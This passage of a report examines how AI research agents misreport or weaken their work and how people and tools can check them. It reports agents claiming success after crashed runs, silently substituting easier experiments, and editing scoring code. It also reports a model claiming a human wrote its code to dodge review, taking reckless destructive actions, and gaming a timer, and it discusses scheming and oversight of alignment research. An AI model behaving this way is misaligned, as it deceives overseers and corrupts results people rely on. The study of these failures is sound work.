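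Alfaqeeh and colleagues concluded that agents mostly misplace real numbers, since 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) appeared in the agents' files. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the researchers slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also appeared in the files, or 72% when large blocks of raw data were left out. Coincidence could therefore account for many of the 47 matches.

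One paper reported an accuracy measure of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files record that number for the baseline. It appears to be a real result attributed to the wrong method. Another paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds. That match is probably a coincidence, and the source of the paper's number is unknown.

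The original judgments also describe papers that don't match the work done. The judge found errors such as a paper claiming 400 passes through the data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. These were more typical than results that an agent had typed into its code and presented as computed, which the judge rarely found. An agent could make such errors by writing its paper from the plan instead of the logs, or by overstating the work to make it look more thorough, and it's impossible to tell which from the files.

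### When the agent changes the experiment

Agents also replace an experiment with an easier one and keep the original name. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) audited 30 attempts by agents to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. It reported that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but it flagged 17 of the 30. In 16 runs the agent left out some of the required experiments, and in six it weakened the procedure without permission.

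One task was to reproduce the results of PEGASUS, a model that writes summaries. The agent should have started from a version already trained on a large collection of text, but the download failed, so it trained a new model from random starting values, making three passes through 50,000 examples. The new model did worse than two rival models that PEGASUS had beaten in the original research. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the original claim was false, even though the agent had never tested it.

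In another task, the agent had to show that a method could learn to control simulated robots. All nine runs crashed, but the agent still claimed success in its report, based on a much simpler pole-balancing exercise.

The overall rates need some caution because Yu and colleagues' software assigned failure types by searching for certain words and phrases. It counted "from scratch", for example, as a sign that the agent had silently weakened the procedure, but a report that contains this phrase may be disclosing the change. The agents also had tight limits on time and hardware. The one task description that the researchers print in full allows 18 hours on a laptop's graphics processor and accepts smaller batches and fewer passes through the data. An engineer with that equipment would also have cut the experiment down. The robot case is harder to excuse, since the report claimed a result that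 the agent didn't have.

Lee and colleagues saw agents narrow the work without permission in 21 of 64 logs, even though those agents had no time limit and much better equipment. So tight budgets may encourage this behavior but can't fully explain it.

### Ordinary work

Most tasks people give agents are shorter than a research paper, and the error rates on them are much lower. Of the 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 described earlier, 4.6% included a guess stated as fact and 1.8% included a false report of finished work. At that rate, about two sessions in a project of a hundred would include a false report, and the person in charge wouldn't know which sessions they were.

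These percentages aren't comparable with the failure rates of whole papers. A paper contains far more claims that could be wrong, and in everyday use a person is often there to object before the work is finished.

A few of the cases involve more than carelessness. Anthropic reports that the model once tried to claim that a human had written its code, which would have avoided a second review. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. A reminder to look for the problem would have helped little in those cases.

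### Can another agent be the questioning colleague?

A human engineer who leaves a known flaw in place may have to explain it to somebody. If agents do the work, other agents could question them about the flaws they leave.

AI agents can clearly ask good questions. A fresh model immediately noticed that AGON's results files were missing their results, and the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues anticipated many of the human authors' objections. But a colleague's question is only useful if someone has to deal with the answer.

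In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues used software and consulting tasks to investigate why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. They traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group does less because others might act. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and when a problem came up, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

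A review may do more good if the agent must then fix what it finds. Yu and colleagues built a harness in which the agent had to compare its report and raw data with the required experiment, correct the code and run it again. When they removed the instructions for this deep audit, the average score for the whole project fell from 44.2 to 38.7 and varied much more. Removing either of the other two checks, on the numbers and on the structure of the code, lowered the score by less than two points. But the score covers much more than honest reporting, so it doesn't show how many known flaws the agent would have left in place without the audit.

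Agents that build on one another's work could also pass a flaw along, as happened when researchers reused the leaked civil-war data. If one agent in the readmission project raised the AUC by using the appointment dates and the harness kept the change, every later agent would have a good score as evidence that the column was useful and no record of anyone objecting to it.

For the readmission project, one option would be to make a single agent responsible for checking for leakage, with a written list of what it must establish before anyone reports an AUC. Raising objections about leakage would then be that agent's job, which might work better than asking every agent to comment on the others' work. The agent would also need a way to ask the hospital questions, because nobody on the team can tell from the files the first agent saw when clerks enter the appointment dates.

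## What do human supervisors stop seeing, and what does that do to safety claims?

Suppose the hospital gives the readmission project to a team of agents and keeps its engineer in charge. She approves the plan, reads the final report and can stop the work at any time. But she will make far fewer informal checks than when she built the models herself, because she made many of them in passing, while fixing a merge or waiting for a run to end.

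A supervisor could still open the files on purpose, but there are too many to review them all. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. Spending five minutes on the training curve and a few predictions from each run would take 58 hours. If she looks at 20 runs chosen at random, and a fault affects 1% of runs, there is an 18% chance that her sample includes even one affected run.

### Watching instead of doing

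Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who oversee automated systems such as industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. And if the machine makes decisions faster or better than the operator, she can't check each one. She can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and an AUC of 0.75 looks acceptable even when it results from data leakage.

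Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants by hand. Automated plants relied on those skills, but the next generation of operators would have no chance to acquire them. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a gain of 0.04 is too large for a small change has probably made hundreds of such changes herself. Someone who has only supervised agents may not recognize that the gain is too large.

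Two recent studies suggest this is a real risk. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients may have differed between the two periods. Spotting a polyp also isn't the same as spotting a strange column, though both depend on noticing something that nobody has pointed out.

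Supervisors also tend to trust an automated system more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. A person may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that experts have the bias as well as novices, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. When AGON's auditor reported that its data were sound, a supervisor with this bias would have seen no reason to open the empty metrics files.

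None of these studies measured how often people who supervise machine learning agents look at raw outputs. Some supervisors may use the time they save to look more carefully. Supervisors also have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators, who had to notice a fault as it happened. An agent's run log is still available the next day, to the supervisor or to someone else.

### How much a paper reveals

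Luo and colleagues tested how much the log helps an auditor detect faults. They used research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was a preview version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it which fault to look for, gave it written rules for detecting that fault, and had it answer yes or no. In one condition it received only the finished paper, and in the other it also received the run logs and code.

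| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Faults caught | False alarms | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on the test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
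| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the papers gave the auditor almost no useful information. For leakage, the auditor did slightly worse than guessing because it flagged sound projects more often than leaking ones.

The low score is probably due to how the researchers made the leaking projects. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so Luo and colleagues edited the code to put the test set into the training set, and changed the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers alone, no reader could have found the leak there. In that case, the low score reflects the limits of the paper more than the auditor's ability, because a report can look the same whether or not the work behind it was sound.

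With the logs and code, the auditor detected leakage more accurately than any other fault. It still missed a third of the projects that had selected results by test score, perhaps because it had to compare the reported experiments with everything else the system had tried. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance for any of the four faults, but Luo and colleagues overstate the strength of the evidence. They report *p*-values below one in ten million for all four, whereas the accuracies for unsuitable benchmarks, with 200 projects in each condition, give a value closer to 0.002.

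An auditor with these error rates would be useful as a filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects leak test data. The auditor flags 83 of them and 198 of the 900 sound projects, so a person examines 281 projects instead of 1,000. About 30% of the flagged projects leak. Of the 719 projects the auditor passes, 17 leak, or 2.4%. That is much lower than the original 10%, but still too high to approve a project without human review if a leak would do serious harm.

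A newer model might do better with the logs, but a leak that puts the whole test set into training is unusually easy to find. The mistake with the appointment dates would be much harder to find, because only the clerks could tell the auditor that using them was wrong.

### From missed errors to a false assurance

Bad predictions on the ward would expose a leak in the readmission model, but bad research about whether a powerful AI system is safe might go unnoticed until the system had done serious damage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) examines this danger. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It considers a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Each generation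 of agents would help assess whether the next one is safe.

They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, meaning that they are not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before releasing a new system, its developer needs an estimate of the probability that the system is scheming. The estimate must be low, and it must also be accurate.
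2. Making the estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge badly in systematic ways.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or agents do it.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to find than people's.
5. Developers can't count on later experience to correct the errors, because by then they may have released a dangerous system.
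6. Nobody yet has a reliable way to train agents to do these tasks well the first time.

So a developer could believe a dangerous system was safe and release it, even if no person or agent had tried to deceive anyone.

One of the fuzzy tasks is deciding what a test result means. A developer can't safely put a system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as questions that test honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the real system. Even work that looks mechanical involves such judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out and interpret what the model does.

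The other task is combining the evidence. Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as scheming, and ten studies test it for scheming. Each study would report "no scheming" 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% of the time for a scheming one. If all ten report "no scheming" and their errors are independent, the odds that the system is safe are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose the studies share an assumption about how such systems behave, and that it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming, and each gives a "no scheming" result 90% of the time whether or not the system is scheming. Overall, a scheming system would pass all ten tests about a tenth as often as a safe one, almost always because the assumption is wrong. The odds in favour of safety are therefore about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that the system is scheming.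 A hundred more studies with the same assumption would leave that chance at 9%.

Each study can be correct given its assumption, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Agents' studies are especially likely to share assumptions because the agents may share weights, training data and training methods. The problem can also arise without agents. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that hidden, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, rating such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, which is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons, but less so if they all depend on the same ability to recognise misalignment.

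### Are agents' errors really harder to find?

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence behind it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. But the developers could report these figures only because they caught the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They claim this will change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

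Agents may make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model being tested what the test is for. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Another reason is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors people notice and does little about the rest. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors of a type that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a type they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch half of the 100 errors. If training then removes each type in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 of the obvious errors and 45 of the subtle ones remain. Reviewers now catch 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%.

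In this example, training reduces uncaught errors from 50 to 41, but it reduces the errors that reviewers find much more, from 50 to 9. Someone who judged the agent by what reviewers found would think it had improved more than fivefold. It is a stronger claim that training leaves more uncaught errors than before, because training would also have to teach the agent to make new subtle errors. This could happen if, for instance, training rewarded the agent for a persuasive account of poor work.

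Faults can also spread if agents choose the measures that other agents try to improve. If one agent proposes a flawed test of honesty, every later project that optimises for that test will inherit the flaw.

### The record of empirical research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, had already made what is probably the strongest case on the other side. Carlsmith also considers what could go wrong with agents that aren't scheming, but he is more hopeful about checking their work. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measure improved. In normal science, they check whether the data fit the hypothesis, whether it makes new, testable predictions, and whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, offers few such tests, so people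 mostly have to evaluate it by thinking about it.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to check it when agents do the work. Those agents could then do a huge amount of research on better ways to check everything else, including conceptual research. He also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want agents to do biology or engineering will need to solve many of the same problems.

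In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, one of the ten, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations. An engineer would want similar evidence for the readmission model, from patients at another hospital.

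Bowkis and colleagues could accept all of these results and still object, because the audit is another substitute for the behaviour that matters. Carlsmith groups experiments on a model's honesty with experiments in biology, since both produce data that can contradict a hypothesis. But Bowkis and colleagues think the difficult step comes after the experiment, when someone decides what it implies about a more capable system in a situation that nobody can safely test. They would count much of that judgment as research that people evaluate badly.

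They also disagree about how much weight to give science's record of correcting its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally corrected them, but they attribute this to repeated attempts over many years and note that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. The civil-war papers support their point about time, since nobody reported the leak in the 2016 paper until 2022. A developer who wants to release a new system within months can't wait six years for an error to be found.

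However, the same case gives Carlsmith some support, because the leak was plain once someone with the data and code looked for it. Agents could run similar analyses with little effort, soon after the original work. The auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues caught 83% of leaks when it had the same kind of material. Carlsmith's optimism therefore seems well founded for errors that leave a trace in code or data, provided someone looks. It is much harder to check whether an agent has missed something. If an agent reports a flaw in a safety test, a person can usually confirm it, but if the agent reports that it found no flaw, the person has to repeat the search or trust the agent.

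Carlsmith calls it "unfortunately plausible" that the plan will fail, whether because of poor evaluation, scheming or a lack of time and money, and he wants developers to slow down if they need more time. Both sides also want experiments on the supervision methods themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. This would show which errors survive review, which neither side yet knows.

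### What outside reviewers could verify

Anthropic's risk reports are among the first safety assessments of this kind that outsiders have examined in detail. METR reviewed them in May, October and November 2026, with different access each time.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but not that the report had established it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It relied instead on evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

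Much of METR's criticism was about a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a METR trial published in 2025, for example, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". An engineer might make the same mistake with a blank cell in the readmission table, and someone who saw only the totals probably wouldn't notice.

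In October, METR assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm because they were misaligned (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Here, too, reviewers changed their view of a system after seeing specific cases as well as a summary.

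METR had far more to examine for its November work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes internal measures of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

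Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain even with full access.

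| Review | What METR could examine | What limited outside readers | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The February report and some non-public material | They didn't have the non-public material | Very low risk, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
| October | Anthropic's internal August report | METR's review had no redactions, but the internal report stayed private | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
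| November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Low risk, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it used neither that power nor its right to redact, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the process. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the same month to give METR's researchers the kind of access to internal systems that employees have. This should let reviewers look for evidence that nobody has selected for them, although they will still have to decide where to look.

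The private and public versions of the August report show how much a summary can leave out. The public version put the speedup in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

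## Can the missing checks be written into tools and procedures?

METR's reviewers judged research that Anthropic had already finished. The hospital's engineer can intervene earlier because she controls the agent's harness and can make it run a check whether or not the agent has found any sign of a problem.

### Checks that run as programs

Many of the recipe checks need only a model and a few examples, so a program can do them. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 such checks with one command. The tool compares the first loss with the loss that guessing would give, and trains on one small batch. It also swaps one example in a batch for another to see whether the outputs for the remaining examples change. Checking a model typically takes about a second.

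Gwardys tested the tool by putting bugs into working models. He used 17 kinds of bug, all of which fail silently. In one, the model never uses one of its layers, and in another, half of the inputs never reach the model. A detection counted only if the healthy version of the same model passed. The table shows the results for 191 models that were not used to develop the tool, and for 2,561 faulty versions of them.

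| Method | Bugs detected | Healthy models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Watching 100 training steps for warning signs | 48% | 13% |
| The checks of an older tool, torchtest | 40% | 24% |
| Fitting one small batch | 22% | 0% |
| Running one training step | 0% | 0% |

Fitting one small batch missed most of the bugs because those bugs don't stop the loss from falling. Some alarms on supposedly healthy models were correct. For example, in GCViT, an image model from a widely used library, the prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch.

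Even a check with a fixed answer can need judgment. With ten classes, some standard image models start with a loss two to six times what random guessing would give, because their default starting weights make them overconfident. A loss that high is questionable but not clearly a bug, so the tool gives a warning instead of a failure. Gwardys suggests paying most attention to warnings that appear after a change.

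The 78% is probably too high for everyday work, since Gwardys chose the bugs and designed checks to catch them. Among 28 reproduced problems from a programmers' question site, nine were silent bugs, and only three of those were of a kind the tool could detect. It flagged all three. Most of the other six were in the code around the model. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so most inputs got the wrong label. An engineer who printed a few examples just before they reached the model would probably have noticed.

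Other bugs appear only once training is under way. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took three and a half months to train on 384 processors. The copies of its weights on different processors drifted apart while the loss curve looked normal. The team took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. *TTrace* (2025) also warns that a faulty training program can produce much the same loss curve as a correct one.

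Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors. It records what happens inside trusted training programs, such as tutorial examples, and infers invariants, which are rules that should hold in a correct run. One might be that every processor's copy of a weight must match. It then compares a new run with these rules and reports any violation. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors that the researchers had reproduced. University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that it did so within a single training iteration, while existing methods caught only two. TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Its main limitation is that it needs correct runs to learn from, and a new kind of model may not have any.

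Neither tool looks for leakage in the way an agent prepares its data. Google's agent system MLE-STAR does (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), though its checker is itself a language model. Before running any solution, the harness extracts the code that prepares the data and passes it to the checker, which rewrites the code if it finds a leak. In one competition without the checker, the agent built new features from the column it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%.

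A second checker compares the code with the task description to see whether the agent has ignored any of the data it received. In a competition about materials, the agent had loaded the main table but overlooked the files describing each material's geometry. Using them reduced the error by about 5%.

These results come from one competition per checker, which is too little to show how many problems the checkers miss. Some corrections also matter much less than others. Nam and colleagues show the checker repairing code that filled missing values with medians from the training and test data combined, but this leak made almost no difference in Sharma's experiments. The appointment dates would probably go undetected, because code that loads a leaking column looks like code that loads any other column.

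Automatic checks can also raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, describes a deliberately oversensitive detector that searched files and run logs for text suggesting that an agent had seen the answers. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, which would take nearly twelve hours to read at two minutes each. People read them all and found no real leaks. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they invented.

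### Testing the agent's conclusion

Another approach is to test the agent as one would test a measuring instrument, by giving it data with a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions about a table. It builds on stability, one of three principles set out in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025). A result is stable if it still holds after reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

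The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the table and answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. The researchers make changes that shouldn't affect the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, shuffle the names while leaving their descriptions correct, or open the question with a claim that the answer is yes or that it is no. Twenty runs with each of these five changes give 100 answers.
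3. They then destroy the signal by shuffling every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer belong together. Another 100 runs, with the same five changes, show how the agent answers when there is nothing to find.
4. The "Yes check" asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws 10,000 random samples from the 100 answers, with replacement, and the check passes if fewer than 5% of the samples have an average of 50 or less.
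5. The "Overlap check" compares the answers on real and shuffled data. If *f* and *g* are the two distributions, the overlap is ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*, which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

A user should distrust a yes that passes the first check but fails the second, because the agent may answer much the same way even when there is no signal. If both checks fail, the data don't support a yes. If only the first check fails, the agent has detected something, but not enough for a yes.

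Suppose the hospital asks two questions and runs the agent ten times on each version of the data. The first question is whether patients who live alone return more often, and suppose they do. The second is whether patients with even record numbers return more often, where any difference is noise. When a question has no obvious answer, the agent tries many tests and reports the best one. The table shows how often it gave each answer.

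| Answer | Living alone, real data | Living alone, shuffled | Even number, real data | Even number, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–39 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–59 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 60–79 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 80–100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Approximate average | 74 | 28 | 70 | 68 |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller shares in each row. For living alone, the only shared row is 60–79, where the smaller share is 1 in 10, so the overlap is 0.1 and the answer passes both checks. For even record numbers, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. The agent is almost as positive about shuffled data as about the real data, so the average of 70 is less convincing than it would look by itself.

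The agent's bad habit alone can produce such answers. If it runs 20 independent tests on noise, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Rewolinski and colleagues applied the checks to 11 published datasets, using GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent. Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The researchers therefore say that a yes is not well supported for six of the 11. The agent's average answer was already no for five of those six, but at least one run on every dataset produced a yes, so someone who ran the agent once could have been misled about any of the six.

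The dataset that passed only the Yes check concerned whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results. The agent's answers averaged 55.8 on the real data and 17.3 on the shuffled data, so it usually distinguished the two. It failed the Overlap check, with an overlap of 0.28, largely because its answers on the real data varied so much that some were as low as those on the shuffled data. The failure was therefore more a sign of an unstable conclusion than of an invented one.

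In some individual runs, the agent did report relationships in noise. In one, it analysed shuffled data on whether having children reduces extramarital affairs. Its tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no relationship, so values this high provide no evidence of one. The agent still answered 80. In other runs, it tried several analyses and based its answer on the one with the smallest p-value.

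People also disagree when they analyse the same data. One of the datasets came from a project in which 29 teams investigated whether darker-skinned football players receive more red cards. When three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the same scale, 76% counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The teams' conclusions also varied more than the agent's.

The full test takes 200 runs for each question, 100 on each version of the data. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs on each version usually gave the same verdict as the full test, but a borderline case about mortgages needed nearly all 100. Repeating the work that many times may be practical for a short analysis, but not for an agent that spends a day building a model.

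The appointment dates would also pass the test. They do predict readmission in the hospital's table, and shuffling the columns would remove that relationship, so the agent would answer yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data.

### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the program that scores its work can raise its score without improving the model. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens and what prevents it. The agents did three ordinary tasks: judging credit risk, recognising images and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They worked in a folder containing the training code, the scoring code and the test data. The harness recorded their edits and the files that training read. It also compared the reported score with a reference score, which in the protected conditions came from clean copies of the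 scoring code outside the folder.

The researchers tested two protections, separately and together. One takes the official score from the clean copy, and the other stops the training program from reading the test data. They first ran scripted attacks that used both kinds of cheating these protections are meant to block, then gave agents a plain instruction to improve the metric.

| Protection | Scripted attack on the scoring code | Scripted use of test data | Agents' runs with a compromised score |
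|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
| Official score computed outside | Fails | Succeeds | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Both | Fails | Fails | 0% |

Each protection stops only one of the two kinds of cheating, so a harness needs both. None of the agents tried to use the test data during training.

The 50% tampering rate is a poor guide to current agents. The two language models were small and old, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Any change to the scoring code counted as attempted tampering, even a clumsy edit that wasn't meant to cheat. The rate was the same for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design may have edited the scoring code every time and the other never.

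The detectors raised no false alarms in 120 runs under each condition, but the agent in those runs changed nothing. A better test would include honest edits, such as fixing a bug in the scoring code.

Computing the score outside the folder increased the median running time by roughly 25% to 31% when agents were working, but by only about 2% when the agent made no changes. Better results may offset some of the extra time, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues got better models when a separate program did the scoring.

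A protected score can still measure the wrong thing. Claude Mythos Preview exploited what the timer measured by moving a computation outside the timed section, so a clean copy of the timer would probably have reported the same speedup. A clean copy of the hospital's scoring program would also give the model with the appointment dates a score of 0.75.

### A second reader

Finding those problems requires checking how the agent got its score. In ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues, an inspection agent does this after a run ends. It reads the run log, the history of saved versions and the changes to each file, looking for edits to the scoring code, results typed in by hand and test data used in training.

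Planting known kinds of cheating helped refine the inspector's instructions, but it gives little evidence of how well the inspector catches kinds that nobody has planted. The inspector also works only after a run has finished. It can stop people from believing a bad result, but by then the run may have taken 24 hours.

An outside reader often lacks the material for such an inspection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 systems that automate research, code was released for 83%, but the seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%. When Luo and colleagues gave an auditor only the finished papers, the auditor did no better than guessing.

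In AGON, Sun and colleagues build second readers into the project by pairing each agent that produces something with a critic that looks for faults in it. The critic hasn't seen the producer's earlier conversation and uses a different language model where possible. During experiments, the scientist agent has to respond to the auditor's criticisms, and when it thinks the work is finished, a separate reviewer can send the work back. A good project often goes through hundreds of these rounds, so the method uses a lot of computing.

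After three months, the developers sorted the 22 kinds of failure they had seen by the least effort that would fix each one.

| Repair | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction | 7 | Setting a five-hour alarm for a job that crashes in seconds |
| A review loop | 3 | Replacing the planned method with a simpler one without saying so |
| A review loop and a person | 4 | Weakening the definition of success until the method passes |
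| A person who writes a new instruction each time | 4 | Stopping to wait for a decision that nobody needs to make |
| A person who watches continuously | 4 | Missing that a robot never touched its object |

Seven of the 22 failures therefore need only a sentence or a block of text, which a person can write once and reuse. Most of the others still involve a person. The final group includes overlooking anomalies and inventing plausible explanations for a bug, which are the failures an engineer's informal checks would be most likely to catch.

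The developers sorted the failures from experience and didn't measure how often each one occurred before and after a repair. The sorting is also inconsistent. In their report's table, they classify accepting a reviewer's criticism without verifying it as fixable by changing the instructions, and giving up after one bad result as fixable by a review loop. Elsewhere in the report, they say AGON has no way to address either failure. They may also be too pessimistic in believing that only humans can notice some anomalies, since a single fresh model noticed that AGON's results files contained no results.

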